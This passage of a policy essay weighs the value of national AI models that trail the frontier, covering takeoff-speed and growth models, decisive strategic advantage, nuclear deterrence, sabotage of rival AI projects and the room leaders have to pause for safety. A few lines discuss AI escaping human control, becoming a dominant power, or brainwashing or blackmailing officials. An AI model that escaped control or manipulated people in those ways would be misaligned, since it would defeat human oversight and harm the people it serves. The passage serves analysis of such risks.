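Audits cover the assistants people already use. A university could ask the main ones the same few hundred questions every month, in several languages, and publish the answers. CEIAS's test shows that even a small organisation can do this. An audit does not fix the assistants, but the government could require good results for public contracts. Waight and colleagues warn that a developer could hide the difference between languages by translating every question internally, which would leave the underlying slant in place, so auditors also need to check answers against known facts.

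Disclosure helps only if it tells people something specific. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which telling some American participants that the model favoured the party they opposed did make it less persuasive. Somebody has to establish which way a model leans before issuing such a warning, and a government regulator might not be neutral. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy against "ideologically motivated distortions" in AI answers, a concern that Calvert calls speculative in *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026). A regulator with the power to define distortion could use that power to protect the government from criticism.

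Giving foreign developers good national-language data avoids the adoption problem, because it improves the products that citizens already choose. A country could license archives of independent newspapers, court rulings and parliamentary debates, so that state media make up less of the text that models learn from. Developers might decline the data or use it badly, and this approach offers no protection against a developer that wants to manipulate people.

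Adapting an open-weight model gives a government more control and can fix much of the language problem and many refusals, but the adapted model has the same trouble attracting users as one trained from scratch. Training from scratch lets a government choose the data more thoroughly. TildeOpen's developers, for example, filtered Russian-language text by topic to keep out state propaganda, which they believe nobody had done before for a language model. This is an advantage for a country targeted by such propaganda, but the country could download TildeOpen instead of repeating the work.

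## How fast or slow AI progress changes the value of a lagging model

The value of a national model that stays one year behind the frontier depends partly on how fast the frontier moves, so it can rise or fall even if the programme that builds the model does not change.

### Fast and slow takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how long AI would take to go from human-level ability to far beyond it, a period he calls the takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, lists his three categories: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. For a country one to two years behind, a takeoff of a few months is about as bad as one of a few days, so it makes sense to call both fast and reserve "slow" for takeoffs lasting many years.

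Bostrom models the speed with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom uses "optimisation power" to mean the effort that goes into improving an AI, and "recalcitrance" to mean how hard the AI is to improve further. He expects effort to grow quickly after "crossover", the point when most of it comes from the AI itself.

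He then compares the length of the takeoff with the usual lag between competing projects, which he puts at a few months to a few years. If takeoff lasts days, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. For lengths in between, either outcome is possible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expect a slow takeoff to preserve something closer to the existing balance of power.

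Later estimates tend to fall in between. Tom Davidson's central estimate, in his 2023 report on takeoff speeds, was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. On that estimate, when the leader's AI could do all cognitive tasks, a country two years behind would have AI only as capable as the leader's had been one year into that period.

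What drives the takeoff also matters. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish a feedback loop in software alone from wider loops in which AI also improves chip technology and, eventually, chip production. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and a "full-stack" explosion, which also needs factories and suppliers, to spread power across many countries and industries. Japan or the Netherlands would have a part in a full-stack explosion even if their own models were poor.

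### The same lag on three growth paths

Today, a follower that lags the leader by L years has the capability that the leader had L years ago. Capability here means a quantity that can be multiplied, such as METR's time horizon.

If progress slows to a plateau, the gap narrows. Suppose the leader halves its remaining distance to some ceiling every year and has reached 90 percent of it. A follower one year behind is at 80 percent. A year later they are at 95 and 90 percent, and the year after that at 97.5 and 95. If the leader stops completely, a follower L years behind catches up in L years.

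If capability grows exponentially at a constant rate g, the leader's capability is always e^(gL) times that of a follower L years behind. If horizons double every four months, g is about 2.08 a year, and a one-year lag gives the multiple of 8 already calculated.

Under accelerating growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the simplest case, capability is proportional to 1 / (T − t), where t is today's date and T is a limit date at which the formula goes to infinity. The follower's capability is then proportional to 1 / (T − t + L), so the leader's multiple is

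(T − t + L) / (T − t).

| Time left until T | Lag of four months | Lag of one year | Lag of two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| One year | 1.33 | 2 | 3 |
| One month | 5 | 13 | 25 |

The gap in this table widens even though the follower always reaches each level exactly L years after the leader, because the leader advances further in each successive period of L years. The first column uses roughly the current lag of open-weight models, which also pull away from the national model. Four years before T, an open-weight model is about 1.15 times as capable as a national model one year behind, and one month before T it is 2.6 times as capable.

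This is an illustration, since nothing real grows to infinity. Chips, electricity and the time experiments take would slow progress at some point before T, and the path would start to look like a plateau. But the limits may be far off. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that each feedback loop could increase effective computing power by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before it hit physical limits. Having 13 times the capability also doesn't mean having 13 times the economic value or military strength, which depend on how a country uses that capability.

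### When the lag itself changes

The leader's multiple can be written as 1 + L / (T − t), where L is the lag and T − t is the time left, so it stays constant only if the lag shrinks in proportion to the time left. A follower that wants to stay at half the leader's capability can be one year behind when a year remains, but only one month behind when a month remains. The lag could shrink this way, because whatever speeds up the leader may also speed up the follower. Katja Grace (2014), discussing *Superintelligence 7*, notes that before crossover most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

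After crossover, this help matters less. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, once AI has automated most of the key bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, because the best AI then also produces the fastest improvements. A growing advantage is plausible but not certain, since the leader may run into diminishing returns first or have its methods stolen.

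Leaders can widen the lag by keeping their best models to themselves. Followers then cannot distil those models, and public comparisons understate the gap. If a leader uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it, a national model that appears to be 12 months behind is 16 months behind the one the leader's own researchers use.

A shortage of chips has a similar effect. Leicht says that the widely quoted training costs of Chinese models mislead governments because they cover only the final training run. A developer also needs computing power for experiments and its own coding agents, and the agents' share will grow as they do more of the research. If a follower without enough chips makes only 80 percent as much progress as the frontier each year, its lag grows from one year to two in five years.

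Competitors may also give up. Leicht notes that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that companies near the frontier see no business in being second-best. In a model of competing blocs by RAND, a US research organisation, wide deployment and reinvestment can also widen the lead until followers can no longer catch up, even if AI doesn't improve itself. A country that adopts AI slowly could therefore fall behind even if its model kept pace.

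Open releases, distillation and staff who change employers all shorten the lag. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, compares such forces in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). A company that hoards its innovations keeps them from rivals, but it gives up the money from selling them and may lose to a competitor that did sell. Spies, hackers and defectors also erode its lead, while lobbying for rules that keep newcomers out extends it. Kokotajlo concludes that even a soft, or gradual, takeoff has a reasonable chance of producing a decisive advantage, because a company would need to keep its ideas secret for only a few years or months. He reached this conclusion after admitting a big mistake in his original argument, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*.

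So far these forces seem roughly balanced, since the lag of open-weight models has hardly changed. This could change abruptly if a few companies stopped publishing.

Governments could also shorten the lag on purpose. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo et al.), countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

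### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI progress is likely to accelerate if AI does enough of the research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that feedback could then overcome diminishing returns. Better AI software would add to research effort, and if each doubling of that effort more than doubled the software's efficiency, each doubling would arrive sooner than the last. They think the evidence suggests this condition may well hold, but it is unclear how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow the loop.

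AI developers report that they are quickly automating their own research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Both companies assessed their own progress, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

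Yet Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration, partly because Claude leads only 26 percent of the work. If that work took no time at all and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would go only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. The calculation is crude, since Claude probably also speeds up work that people lead, but it shows how the share of work AI leads can rise very fast before the overall pace changes much. *Superintelligence 6* gives a similar example in which Google's employees spend 0.5 percent of their hours searching the web. If searches became 10 percent faster, the company would save 0.05 percent of its working time.

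Outside measurements conflict on whether AI progress is accelerating. METR's time horizons have been doubling faster than they did before 2024, while Epoch AI's index has risen steadily since then, by about 15 points a year. The exponential path currently fits better than the accelerating one. That is limited reassurance for a country whose programme will take four years to deliver, because a share that rose from 1 to 26 percent in six months could pass half well before then.

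Evidence for a plateau is weaker. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a scenario in which models still struggle with basic reasoning in 2026, American investment stalls, and smaller local models gain ground from 2027. The reasoning failures have not happened, but the argument that a stall would help local models is still sound.

### Carnegie's four worlds

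The effect of fast progress also depends on whether everyone can copy it, so Winter-Levy and colleagues combine speed with the frontier premium. They call the world of fast progress and a large premium Chokepoint World, and the names of their other three worlds fit the remaining combinations. Their strategy for Chokepoint World is to hold a position in the AI supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut a country off. The other strategies in the table follow from the same reasoning, and the last column is a judgement.

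| World | Progress | Premium | Strategy | Use of a trailing national model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Put cheap models to work sooner than others do | Good enough for most work, but so are open weights |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise companies and public services quickly around models that anyone can get | Small, since better models are freely available |
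| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Qualify for a high tier through agreements and security standards | Covers routine work for those in a low tier |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Hold a bottleneck in the supply chain | Keeps basic services running, but can't replace the frontier |

The four worlds are probably not equally likely. Winter-Levy and colleagues note that scaling up computing power could both speed up progress and widen the lead. They also expect the world to move between quadrants, and recommend supply-chain leverage because it is valuable in almost all of them.

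Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, warns that a country might be able to use such leverage only once before providers find another source. Building a new bottleneck takes years, so losing the leverage is a bigger problem when progress is fast.

A trailing national model has its best chance where the premium is large and open releases have stopped, because it then has no free competitor. The country is in a much better position there if progress is slow than if it is fast. In Chokepoint World, the national model would be the only one the country could rely on, but it would matter less each year in any contest with the leader.

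### What faster progress does to each use

Faster progress probably makes a trailing model more valuable as a fallback, because the model reaches any fixed standard sooner when the frontier does. If a task needs a time horizon three doublings beyond today's frontier, a model one year behind will be able to do it in two years if horizons double every four months, and in about 2.6 years if they double every 196 days. Restrictions are also likely to become more frequent as models get more dangerous, and each day without the frontier will cost more. In the hypothetical country whose fallback was worth €114 million a year, suppose that the number of cutoffs and the daily loss both double, and that the fallback restores only 40 percent of the normal benefit instead of 75 because services now depend on agents it can't match. The fallback would still be worth about €240 million a year. It would be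 worth less than before only if it restored less than about 19 percent, which could happen near the end of the accelerating path. Stored open weights gain value in the same way, so faster progress favours a national model over them only if new open-weight releases stop.

In bargaining, faster progress makes the model worth more in money but weaker as leverage. In the earlier example, a domestic model worth 40 during the talks lowered the price of frontier access from 60 to 40. If access becomes worth 400 and the domestic model 80, the model lowers the price from 210 to 170. The saving doubles but falls from a third of the price to less than a fifth. Security objections in Washington would probably grow too, and a trailing model does nothing to address them. Davidson's plan at Forethought relies instead on the United States needing its allies to beat China. A fast takeoff might end that need,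 so a country would have to get its guarantees early.

Faster AI progress hurts cyber defence the most. A country with a fixed lag is exposed to each new class of flaws for the same number of months, but new classes arrive more often. If each exposure lasts nine months and a new class arrives every six months, the country is exposed to an average of 1.5 classes at once. If a new class arrives every two months, the average is 4.5. For a defender using the same open weights as the attackers, each exposure lasts two months, so the average rises from a third of a class to one. The older model remains useful for triage, but money for faster patching becomes more valuable.

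Faster progress lowers the model's value as a source of information by driving away its users. If foreign assistants can book a trip, file a tax return and run a small business while the domestic one can only chat, few people will keep using the domestic one. A plateau would help the national assistant keep its users, since they would have less reason to prefer the foreign product.

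## What a follower can do against a decisive advantage

Nick Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). That is a much higher standard than being far ahead. The United States has a vastly larger economy than North Korea and thousands more nuclear warheads, but it has been unable to remove the Kim regime or make it give up its nuclear weapons. Similarly, a country could produce most of the world's goods, or have by far the best drones, and still be unable to compel some governments.

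In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which lets its holder succeed while losing almost nothing. A leader whose advantage is decisive but not overwhelming would win any fight but might still decide that a particular one isn't worth it.

The argument that a trailing model is worthless against such a leader has four premises:

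1. Superior AI gives its owner capabilities that defeat retaliation, including nuclear retaliation.
2. Those capabilities arrive before other countries can respond.
3. The leader is willing to use them.
4. An older model does not restore a country's ability to resist.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* comes close to accepting all four. It treats access to AI as the factor that overwhelmingly determines who prevails, especially once AI does most AI research.

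### Whether AI can defeat nuclear retaliation

A nuclear deterrent works if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy some of the attacker's cities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the fear that AI could find an opponent's submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence.

The political scientist James Fearon gives the most detailed reply in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). To disarm a nuclear-armed defender, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores almost simultaneously, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. The defender can add decoys and disconnect its command system from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would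 leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Smugglers move huge volumes of drugs across guarded borders, and Fearon sees no reason why a state could not move small nuclear devices the same way. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

Suppose a country hides 50 launchers separately and the leader has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. If the leader has a 99 percent chance against each launcher, the chance of destroying all 50 is about 61 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the leader needs a 99.9 percent chance against each.

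This assumes that the launchers fail independently. An attack on the command system is more worrying because it could disable all 50 at once. Fearon thinks the effects would be temporary, so the leader would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

He admits that he has no answer if AI can brainwash or blackmail the people who would give the order. Rendall and colleagues go further and compare humans speculating about superintelligence to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, including predictions that AI will succeed. A leader that cannot be sure of success has to risk its own cities, so the first premise looks doubtful where the target has well-hidden nuclear weapons, though most middle powers have none.

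### Time, restraint and existing forces

A country could have years to respond to new hardware but only hours to respond to new software, because a cyberweapon needs no factory. A design for a drone swarm is no use until someone builds the drones. Fearon points out that this takes factories, production lines and thousands of small decisions, and that armed forces then have to learn to use the result. Forethought once estimated that factories and machines would double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work, but it later considered much faster growth more plausible. At one doubling a year, a leader that needed 16 times as many robot factories would take four years to build them, and other countries would see the construction. At one doubling a month, it would take four months.

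The leader may also hold back. Forethought argues that an American attempt to dominate other democracies would conflict with many Americans' values and cost American companies foreign sales. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, neither superpower has settled what winning the AI race would mean, and both are divided over whether it will end in a military contest. These limits are real but could fail. Forethought also warns that a small group could use obedient AI to seize power, and such a group could ignore voters and companies. A country that relies on the restraint of foreign voters has also already lost much of the independence it wanted to protect.

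An older model could still help the forces a country already has. It could schedule repairs, sort intercepted messages, plan where to put decoys, and keep railways and hospitals working during an attack. This would make a war harder for the leader to win, though it wouldn't change the outcome. If the leader's advantage is decisive but not overwhelming, the added difficulty might be enough to deter it from attacking. That modest benefit is probably the most a trailing model could offer here. An open-weight model could do the same jobs, and the resistance would matter less as the leader's forces improved.

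### The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Four years is a longer lead than most people expect in AI, yet the United States did not dominate the world. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, Czechoslovakia's communists took power in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade.

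One reason is that the United States had few bombs, roughly nine in 1946 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself force a surrender or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe. The monopoly was therefore a huge lead in one kind of weapon but well short of a decisive advantage. American restraint was another reason. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and others wanted to threaten war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy, but Truman did not do so.

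An AI lead could turn out differently from the early American lead in nuclear weapons. A developer can copy a finished model onto all its chips within hours, whereas the United States had to produce the material for every bomb slowly and at great expense. Unlike bombs, AI also already does some of the work of building its successor.

The Soviet Union also gained security from its first few bombs, even though the Americans had many more, because a few bombs are enough to destroy several cities. Nuclear deterrence is therefore a threshold use, meaning that a country needs only enough bombs to do such damage, however many its rival has. A country that reaches the leader's AI level of two years ago gains no comparable safety, since the leader's newer systems may be able to defeat the older ones. The Soviet Union's success with a late nuclear deterrent is thus not a reason to build a late AI model.

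In one respect, an AI leader would start from a weaker position than Truman did in 1946. No other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons then, but eight countries besides the United States have them today.

### A model without a deterrent, and a deterrent without a model

Two hypothetical countries, Arden and Belmar, face the same AI leader. Arden has a national model two years behind the frontier but no nuclear weapons, while Belmar has 50 well-hidden nuclear missiles but no AI model.

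The leader demands that Belmar and Arden accept governments it has chosen. Belmar can refuse, because the leader might lose several cities if it invaded. Arden can use its model to keep ministries running, catch some intruders in its networks and move its troops more efficiently. But the leader has a better model for all of these tasks and would not risk losing a city by invading Arden, so Arden will probably have to submit.

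Now the leader asks for something smaller, such as a tax exemption for its companies, and threatens to cut off AI services. Belmar's missiles are useless here because nobody believes it would start a nuclear war over a tax. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which a weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one by accepting more risk, but neither side would risk much over a tax exemption. Arden can at least hold out for a while by switching to its own model. Arden is therefore better protected than Belmar against losing a service, but much worse protected against domination.

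If the leader loses control of its AI, both the leader and the follower are in danger. Deterrence depends on an opponent caring whether its cities are destroyed, and an AI pursuing its own goals may not care. Rendall and colleagues warn that an escaped superintelligence could itself become the dominant power.

Few governments can choose to be in Belmar's position. Nearly all middle powers have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and a secret programme could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. Germany, Japan and South Korea rely on American nuclear protection, which would not help against a threat from the United States. Britain has its own warheads, but its Trident missiles come from a pool it shares with the US Navy. France depends less on American help.

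In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that if the best AI gives a decisive economic and military advantage, a country either owns a frontier system or is at the mercy of those who do. Anything short of competing at the frontier is then "sovereignty theatre". He writes that nobody disputes this logic, but critics, including himself, dispute its premises. They argue that the market might leave room for fast followers, the United States might prove reliable enough, or a different technical approach might catch up.

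If Fearon is right, however, Belmar can refuse a demand that threatens its survival even though it owns no frontier system. Leicht's conclusion is much harder to dispute for Arden, which resembles most of the countries now paying for national models. If Arden's government justifies its programme as protection against domination, it is promising something that a model two years behind the frontier can't deliver. It would be unfair to call a programme "theatre" if it only aims to keep public services running.

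### Economic dominance without an attack

A leader might also come to dominate without attacking anyone, which would leave a nuclear deterrent with nothing to deter. Forethought asks whether one country could simply outgrow all the others. If every economy grows at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, and its growth rate rises with its size. Forethought describes this with the equation

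Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant. Take two isolated economies, one of size 2 and the other of size 1, and let k be 0.1 a year. After four years the larger economy is six times the size of the smaller one, and after four and a half years it is 11 times the size.

Trade weakens this effect because countries that trade grow as a bloc. A leader with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share today, would fall behind if the rest of the world traded with each other. It would need more than half of world output before it could pull ahead. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent.

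No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that suddenly stopped trading would suffer too. In Forethought's illustration, output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level everywhere, but the leader keeps its share of world output and grows faster than other countries once it recovers.

Other countries would copy the leader's technology, according to the objection Forethought takes most seriously. American AI companies could earn the most by telling workers in existing German factories how to build better machines, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales across the whole economy. Forethought thinks the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop the spread of technology.

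A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disputes how much would leak, arguing that once AI systems do the research, no humans need to know the secrets, so foreign spies would have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, could outgrow everyone else if other countries neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong trade embargo. This is a good reply about research secrets, but it does less to explain how the leading country would stop foreigners from taking apart a robot they had bought.

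If Forethought is right about copying, a follower's factories and engineers protect it better than its model does. It would have to use them early, since a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, including the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth.

### Stopping the leader by sabotage

Rivals might also prevent a decisive advantage by damaging the project that would produce it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), a safety researcher and two technology executives, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their proposal, rivals would preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, and the threat would deter states from trying. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that no superpower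 would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into an insurmountable advantage.

Sabotage could start with cyberattacks on training runs, or with hired criminals cutting cables, and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. Delaney estimates how likely this is to work if the United States leads and China responds. He gives a 70 percent chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. He considers each step more likely than not, but the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. These probabilities are one researcher's guesses.

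The biggest weakness is the lack of a clear line to defend. A leader can keep adding chips without any single step seeming worth a war, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear strike. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over something that looks so harmless, though they think one might take the risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that a nuclear power would take that risk if research is easy to observe, and that the result would be a highly destructive war between superpowers.

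A middle power would have little control over any of this. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because Russia cannot otherwise compete in AI. The same reasoning would apply to a middle power with skilled hackers, but one without nuclear weapons would have much more to fear from retaliation, and an older model would not help it much against the leader's defences. If a country hosts the leader's data centres in return for access to the leader's models, those data centres would be targets on its own territory.

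### Binding the leader's AI

If middle powers can't stop the leader from building superintelligence, they might still influence what that superintelligence refuses to do. Davidson's essay for Forethought, which proposes threatening to side with China, adds a second stage in case middle powers can't stay strong by other means. They would use whatever leverage they still had to demand that American superintelligence refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become as rich as it liked, so in the optimistic case it would give up only the option to do things it doesn't want to do.

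Davidson also sets out the pessimistic case, which is more convincing. The rule would have to survive retraining, new laws, the development of a stronger AI, and an American military strike on the data centres where the bound AI runs. If humans can still change the rule, it does not bind them, so the United States would have to hand over political and military power to AI permanently. Inspectors would struggle to verify such a promise, because they would need to determine who would win if people tried to remove the AI. Delaney considers a similar rule in the document that tells a model how to behave, and doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit on its own power.

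A weaker version might still be useful. If the AI in American military systems refused illegal orders, a government that wanted to dominate its allies would first have to retrain or replace it, which would take time and might alert people inside the government. Davidson suggests pressing now for rules that require AI to refuse such orders, and for publishing the instructions given to AI that the government uses.

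He also wants allies to demand kill switches on American data centres, so that they could retaliate if Washington withdrew access once it no longer needed their chips. The United States seems unlikely to agree, because that would expose its most valuable infrastructure to the kind of threat its allies are trying to escape.

### Before the advantage exists

A middle power can ally with a superpower and hope that it wins, an option that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the "Vassal's Wager". For this to work, the superpower would have to develop superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. Even then, the middle power would have no recourse if the superpower later broke its promises. Davidson adds that the longer a country waits to ask for guarantees, the less it can offer in return, so a government needs to recognise early that a decisive advantage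 may be coming.

That is difficult because governments disagree about what kind of race they are in. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one side that fears "utter strategic subordination" if a rival gets superintelligence first, and another that sees an ordinary technological competition. A ministry without its own experts has to trust one side without being able to check its claims.

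People who have trained a large model can probably judge a leader's claims better than people who have only used one. They know roughly how many chips a training run needs and which results look implausibly good. A national programme can produce such people, but so can a testing institute. Britain's AISI has tested the leading American models even though Britain has no frontier model of its own, and it could not have learned what those models can do by studying an older one.

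Experts could also watch for signs that a leader was pulling away. Developers might keep their best systems in-house for longer, researchers might stop publishing, and data centres might use far more electricity than sales of AI services could explain. None of these signs would prove much alone, and a leader with good security could hide some of them.

The same expertise is useful to an alliance, which would otherwise have to trust what its strongest member says about its own systems. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends sharing sovereignty with other countries as one way to gain influence. A two-year-old model would add little to a group that could download a better one. Testers, chip-making tools or reliable electricity would add more. Leicht discusses such a coalition to build frontier AI, and warns that Washington could break it up by offering one member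 large data centres and an exemption from export controls.

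## Whether followers reduce the leader's room to pause

If a leading developer loses control of its AI, other countries suffer too, so they benefit if the leader has time to work on safety. A developer six months ahead of everyone else can pause for about six months to do that work and still be level with its closest rival when it resumes. A trailing national model shortens the time available for a pause only if its developer is the closest capable rival that continues development.

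In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic has since delayed one training run. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it has used the time to move dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, fix more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and begin training sensitive models on isolated machines. Some of this work protects the lead, since a rival that stole the weights would catch up at once.

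### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams, so if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

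Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. To win, the second team has to be less safe than the leader by at least Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can expect at most s − Δ from winning and s(1 − e) from letting the leader win. It has no reason to compete as long as

s ≤ Δ / e,

so the leader can be that safe without being overtaken. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4. If the gap is also 0.5 instead of 0.2, the leader can take every precaution.

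A third team further back does not appear in this formula, so a national project that everyone knows to be far behind does not make the leader any less safe. Adding a team raises the average risk because the model assigns capabilities at random, and the new team may turn out to be close to the leader. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
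|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| All capabilities | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every case compared, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that it has a close rival, has an added reason to take chances. Having more teams usually raises the risk. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams lower the risk because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

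The model assumes that teams choose their safety level once, that their capabilities never change, and that one winner takes everything, so it can't be used to estimate how many months a leader can pause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on developers who ignore safety. Equal harm seems the better assumption for an AI that escapes human control, while harm only to careless developers fits a faulty product that ruins its maker.

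*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the fear of coming second removes the value of waiting, and developers race as if there were no risk, however large the shared catastrophe. Even if that is right, the fear depends on the leader believing that a rival could beat it, and a project 18 months behind is unlikely to be that rival.

### Which rival sets the limit

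Suppose an American developer leads an American competitor by two months, a Chinese open-weight developer by four months and a national project by 18 months. Assume that if the leader pauses, the others keep advancing at the leader's previous pace.

| Who keeps going | Longest delay before a rival draws level |
|---|---|
| All three | 2 months |
| The Chinese developer and the national project | 4 months |
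| Only the national project | 18 months |

The leader can stop for three months if its American competitor stops too. After that pause, the Chinese developer would still be a month behind and the national project 15 months behind, so cancelling the national project would not give the leader any more time.

The national project reduces the leader's room to pause only if both nearer rivals join the pause and the delay approaches 18 months. Amodei's "extra year or two" could fall on either side of that limit. With a one-year delay, the leader would still reach the critical level six months before the national project, but with a two-year delay it would get there six months after. The same applies if the leader slows down instead of stopping, as long as it reaches that level equally late.

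A better national model would leave the leaders less time to pause. If several middle powers pooled their resources and got within six months of the frontier, a pause by all the American and Chinese developers could last only six months unless the joint project also paused. The joint project would therefore restrict a pause more than several weak national ones, though governments would have only one project to bring into an agreement.

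Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects an international agreement would be needed. A slowdown that long could also give today's trailing projects time to reach the critical level. If five of them could do so, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping to the agreement, the chance that all five would keep to it would be about 59 percent.

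The pauses that developers have tried use up much less of their lead. Lifland estimates from his model that postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continues, as Anthropic is doing, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland expects that continuing to do this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. All these figures are very uncertain, but even the largest is a small fraction of an 18-month lag.

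### Whether followers keep moving

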